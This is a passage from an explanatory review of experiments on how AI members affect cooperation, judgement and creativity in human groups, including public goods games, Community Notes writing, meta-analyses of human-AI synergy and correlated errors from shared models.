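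Players saw only the total, so they could not tell whether a low figure came from the bot or from one of the people, and the bot was only a quarter of the group. People might also react very differently to a machine that they can see contributing nothing.

Another weakness is that 44 participants (18.6 per cent) doubted that the group was as described. Excluding them raised the model's label coefficient from 1.09 to 3.05 tokens in favour of the human-labelled groups. The coefficient was still far from significant, but Mutzner and colleagues report the equivalence test only for the full sample.

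### Why the machine penalty appears in other groups

Makovi and colleagues, whose work does not involve Yasseri, found a clear machine penalty in a very similar game. Nearly 2,000 people in the US played 20 rounds in groups of four, with 20 units to allocate per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Everyone was human, but some participants believed their three partners were machines. When players saw only group totals, those participants contributed 2.4 to 4.0 fewer units per round, or 12 to 20 per cent of what they had to give. Mutzner and colleagues used a margin of 5 per cent. Makovi and colleagues also included groups as a random effect in their model.

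Mutzner and colleagues offer two reasons why the penalty did not appear in their experiment: totals hide what the AI does, and the human majority may act as a buffer. The first can't be enough on its own, because Makovi and colleagues found the penalty when players saw only totals. The second has better support. Makovi and colleagues ran extra groups in which participants believed that only one or two of the others were machines, and these groups contributed as much as supposedly all-human ones. This comparison was exploratory, but its setup closely resembles one bot among three people.

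The structure of the game may explain why the other humans matter. Everyone gets an equal share of the pool, so a player cannot withhold tokens from the machine without also withholding them from the people. If all the partners are machines, no other person seems to lose anything. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) indirectly supports this explanation. In its experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous and reciprocal towards a machine when they knew a human would receive its earnings. The explanation would also fit the exploitation that Bazazi and colleagues observed, since their participants faced each AI alone.

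On this reading, both results can hold, because people may cooperate less with machines and still cooperate normally in a group that contains one. It is an open question what would happen in mixed groups if players could see that the AI in particular was free-riding, or could reward or penalize it specifically.

Makovi and colleagues tested rewards and punishments in groups where participants believed that all their partners were machines. Players could pay 4 units to give another player 12, or to take 12 away. Either option alone raised contributions, but participants still gave less than those who believed their partners were human. When players had both options, the gap was no longer detectable. Players punished at only 2 to 4 per cent of opportunities, so the effect of punishment probably came mostly from the threat. With rewards alone, participants tended to cut their contributions after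 receiving two or three rewards, as if checking how little they could give and still earn them. They did not do this when punishment was also possible.

Makovi and colleagues tentatively favor using rewards alone on platforms where users can't tell who is a bot. Adding punishment did not increase cooperation between people who believed their partners were human, and it can cause resentment.

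## When AI makes a group's judgement better or worse

Most of the cooperation experiments measured how much people gave or yielded to others, not whether a group got its answer right. In Yasseri's main theoretical work on group judgement, a 2024 paper, he and Hao Cui argue that humans and AI can achieve more together than either can alone.

### A network in three layers

Cui and Yasseri describe a hybrid group as a network with three layers. Each node is a person, an AI agent, or a subgroup that behaves as one unit. In the simplest version, the same nodes appear in every layer, but the links between them differ. Linked members exchange messages or data in the information layer, and interact bodily in the physical layer, as a factory worker does with a robotic arm. The cognition layer holds mental processes such as remembering, making sense of a problem and deciding. Nobody can observe its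 links directly, and Cui and Yasseri concede they are hard to determine. Links also run between layers, for example when a message changes what a colleague believes.

People in a group differ visibly, in age or gender, and less visibly, in personality, thinking style and values. AI agents differ in function, from assistant to manager, and in how human they seem. Research on human teams suggests that a mixture of thinking styles helps up to a point by bringing in more ideas, but too much variety hurts because members struggle to understand each other. Cui and Yasseri report a similar pattern for the number of connections in a group. Differences in values are mostly associated with more conflict. AI also makes the size of a group uncertain, since ten agents that run on one language model could count as ten members or as one.

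One of the paper's cases is citizen science, in which volunteers help researchers classify data. On Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies by shape, and algorithms learn from their answers to sort more. AI makes such projects more efficient, but it can also drive volunteers away. In the framework's terms, a gain in the information layer, which carries the images and labels, can cause a loss in the cognition layer, which includes the volunteers' motivation. If all the volunteers left, the AI's performance would decline too.

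A project manager can use this to decide what to watch, but not to predict how many volunteers will leave or when. The framework has no rule for how strongly a change in one layer affects another. The inverted-U claims are closer to predictions, but only if researchers specify the location of the peak in advance. Otherwise they can explain any improvement or decline by choosing afterwards which side of the peak the group was on. The layers are also loosely defined. In describing the flash crash, Cui and Yasseri put financial transactions in the physical layer and data streams in the information layer, although an electronic trade is itself data. For now, researchers can use the framework as a vocabulary and a checklist, but they can't refute it with an experiment.

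### How well people do without AI

Two of Yasseri's experiments, neither of which involved AI, show what a machine would have to improve on. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020; journal version 2023), Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri had 195 people classify photographs from motion-triggered cameras in a national park in Mozambique. Participants first trained alone for 30 minutes, half on a broad range of animals, such as lions and baboons, and half on eight antelope species that look much alike. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on antelope photographs, 49 people alone and the rest in 73 pairs. Each pair shared a screen and had to agree on whether an animal was present, its species, the number of animals, what they were doing and whether any were young. Participants were not told whether their answers were right.

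The pairs were slower. The comparison counts both members' working time, so a pair had to get through twice as many photographs as one person in the same period to match that person's speed. Part of what the paper calls a coordination cost therefore comes from two people looking at the same picture. Antelope-trained people who worked alone also improved more at naming species, by 40 per cent over their starting level, compared with 24 per cent for antelope-trained pairs.

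A partner did help on the hardest question, which was about species. Pairs with one antelope-trained member answered it more accurately than generally trained people working alone (p = 0.036) or together (p = 0.018). Pairing made no consistent difference to accuracy on the other four questions. Straub and colleagues made many comparisons, so these p-values are only suggestive.

The answer key pooled the labels of at least 25 volunteers per photograph, who classified the images without conferring. Such pooled labels are about as accurate as those of expert zoologists. For this kind of task, an AI teammate would have to do better than pooled separate answers as well as a pair of people talking.

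Pooling works for labels but not for writing. On X, volunteers write Community Notes that add context to misleading posts, but each note has one author and other volunteers only rate it. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), a study Yasseri supervised, tested whether writing together would produce better notes. In the summer of 2023, 432 Democrats and Republicans each wrote a note on one of 40 political posts, then discussed it by chat with a randomly assigned partner and agreed on a joint version. The experiment varied the chat nicknames, which either revealed each partner's party or were neutral.

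Three PhD students from outside the US rated the notes for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 10. Notes written alone averaged 2.9, and joint notes averaged 3.4. The joint note scored 0.76 points higher than the average of the pair's individual notes when the partners' nicknames were neutral, but only 0.16 points higher when the nicknames showed their politics. Ratings by separate panels of Democrats and Republicans, 1,610 people in all, showed gains of about half a point for pairs with neutral nicknames and none for pairs with political ones.

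Everyone wrote alone first, so some of the overall improvement may come from having a second try. This does not affect the comparison between nicknames, because both groups worked in the same order. The loss also appeared in pairs from the same party, so hostility between opponents cannot fully explain it. Pairs who saw each other's politics lengthened their notes less, but this accounted for only part of the difference. An analysis of the chats found no significant change in how partisan or quarrelsome they were. Political diversity helped only on Republican posts, where mixed pairs gained 0.78 points and Republican pairs gained 0.11.

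Juncosa and colleagues suggest that platforms should expose writers to opposing arguments without revealing who holds which political views. An AI intermediary might do this. *Using LLMs to Advance the Cognitive Science of Collectives* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which a language model summarised people's statements on contested issues such as abortion. Participants then ranked and criticised the summaries, and the process led to consensus. However, a Community Note must also be accurate, and consensus does not guarantee accuracy.

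### Pescetelli on forecasts and recommender systems

Niccolo Pescetelli, one of Yasseri's co-authors on the 2024 review, also studies how algorithms affect what groups believe. His *A Brief Taxonomy of Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) sorts the ways of combining people and algorithms to make forecasts along two axes. The first runs from a lone forecaster to a connected group, and the second from algorithms that use only information about the event to ones that also take account of the task and the forecasters. An algorithm that takes account of the forecasters might, for example, give less weight to estimates from someone who is habitually overconfident. The taxonomy does not test whether the more elaborate designs forecast better.

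In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (2022), Pescetelli, Daniel Barkoczi and Manuel Cebrian simulated a population in which one account in a hundred was a bot. A recommender system learned what to show the accounts from their behaviour. The bot could shift opinion without interacting with other accounts directly, because its activity changed what the system recommended. Researchers who count only replies and reposts would miss this influence. The simulation contained no real people, so it shows that bots could influence opinion this way, but not how much they do so on an actual platform.

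### Augmentation is common, synergy is not

An experiment has to measure humans alone, AI alone and the two together to test whether the combination beats either alone. Researchers call it augmentation when humans with AI beat humans alone, and synergy when they also beat AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Yasseri was not involved in the study, though he and Almaatouq were among the co-authors of a 2024 article on language models and collective intelligence. The study reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

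Augmentation was 0.64, so AI clearly helped people. Synergy was −0.23, which means that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The result depended on the task and on who was better to begin with:

| Experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis | Synergy (g) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
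| Creation of open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 results and could be zero, although it differs significantly from the loss on decisions. The test is also slightly biased against the combination of human and AI, because the baseline is whichever of the two scored higher alone in the experiment. When their scores are close, the higher one is often due to luck. This bias cannot explain the large losses where the AI was well ahead.

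Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the two together 90. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 and the two together 69. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People who know a subject well may also be better at telling when to overrule the AI, while others may overrule it when it is right.

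AI models are now far stronger than the ones in these experiments. If the pattern holds, more tasks will move into the bottom row as AI improves, where a human who makes the final decision makes the result worse than the AI's alone. The same three researchers have since studied newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Augmentation was 0.53 and synergy was −0.35. The interval for synergy (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so it is not clear that the loss has grown, but better models have not turned it into a gain. Without outlying experiments, the estimate was −0.20, still significantly below zero.

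Only 54 experiments in the update measured AI alone, compared with 451 that measured augmentation. A company that reads only the augmentation experiments will learn that its staff do better with AI, but not whether the AI would have done better without them. Vaccaro and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that humans may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, which an average score can hide.

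Both meta-analyses start from a human alone, so they provide little evidence about groups of several people. But they weaken the broadest version of Yasseri's argument. Cui and Yasseri write in their conclusion that AI "in combination with human intelligence, leads to superior performance". As a general rule, this is true in comparison with humans alone but not with AI alone. Their narrower claim, that humans and AI *can* surpass either alone, is still correct, since the bird experiment is an example.

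### When everyone gets the same help

AI can improve each person's judgement and still make the group's worse. Suppose each of n people makes an error of typical size s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average is then s × √(r + (1 − r)/n). For 100 people with independent errors, this is 0.1 s. If they all consult the same AI model, and it halves each person's error but gives the errors a correlation of 0.2, the typical error of the average rises to about 0.23 s.

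How much people's contributions converge is an empirical question. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue from existing research in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that relying on the same few models makes people's language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. Sucholutsky and colleagues warn that models often produce a narrower range of responses than real populations, even when researchers give the models different personas.

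Adding AI agents as members can have a different effect from giving every member the same assistant. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had groups search for a hidden word. In each of ten rounds, a new player made ten guesses, saw how close each was in meaning to the target, and passed on the best one. Some groups consisted only of people and others only of copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In hybrid groups, the researchers randomly assigned either a person or the AI to each round, and did not tell the people that some guesses might come from a machine.

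Hybrid groups had the highest average score over all rounds, at 87.8 points, and all-Gemini groups the lowest, at 65.3. The AI almost always searched close to the hint, even a poor one, so it got stuck. Only 37 per cent of the words guessed in an all-Gemini game were distinct, compared with 58 per cent in a hybrid game. People jumped to new areas when the hint was weak, and the AI then explored those areas efficiently. The roles were reversed in the colour puzzle, where slightly random bots freed people who were stuck.

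The AI did much better in groups with people than in groups of its own copies, whereas people's scores barely changed. The all-human groups had caught up with the hybrid groups by the last two rounds, so the hybrid groups improved faster but didn't reach a better final answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash is well behind current models, and a stronger model might not get stuck in the same way.

Sucholutsky and colleagues report a similar benefit from an experiment with 625 participants in a network of people and language models. Participants chose and rewrote their neighbours' stories, and the hybrid groups produced more diverse stories than all-human or all-AI groups. These results are consistent with the worry about sameness, because in both experiments people added their own ideas and the AI was only one kind of member. An office where everyone drafts with the same assistant is closer to the example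 of the 100 correlated judgements.

### Designing for interaction and variety

Yasseri's position has become more guarded. In 2024, he and Cui called combining human and artificial intelligence the ideal strategy for solving problems. In October 2026, he and colleagues wrote that "complementarity is an empirical achievement". In their view, it depends on how people interpret what machines do, divide up tasks, and organise reliance and responsibility, and the same interdependence between people and machines can lead to exploitation, correlated errors or weaker cooperation. The later position fits the meta-analyses better, but it is also harder to prove wrong unless they specify in advance which arrangement should work for which task.

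In a 2024 review with advice for engineers and regulators, Tsvetkova, Yasseri, Pescetelli and Werner recommend that engineers design AI for interaction with people and other machines, not only for its performance in isolation. There is good evidence that AI should at least be tested this way. In the word search, an AI's score on its own did not show how it would do once people joined in. Similarly, a smooth ride did not show how automatic steering affected drivers' willingness to take turns.

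There is less evidence about what engineers should build. The most promising approach is to give humans and AI separate parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis divided the task in a fixed way, and the gain was uncertain. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that some division of labour was associated with more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). They did not correct for the number of factors they examined, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Explanations from the AI were associated with more augmentation in the update but had made no significant difference in 2024.

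The review advises regulators to manage the diversity of machines. Correlated errors cancel out less when judgements are combined, which supports this aim. So does the flash crash, in which similar algorithms deepened the fall. Direct evidence that diversity improves results is more limited. When Li and colleagues mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the groups scored 72.8, compared with 65.3 and 64.1 for the two models separately. The gain was small, and the all-AI groups still scored far below the hybrid ones.

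A rule that required several suppliers might not make AI models' errors more diverse. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from one company check the work of another company's models, and they caution that models from different families may still make similar errors. To regulate diversity, an authority would have to test whether models fail on the same cases, because counting the companies in the market would not show this.
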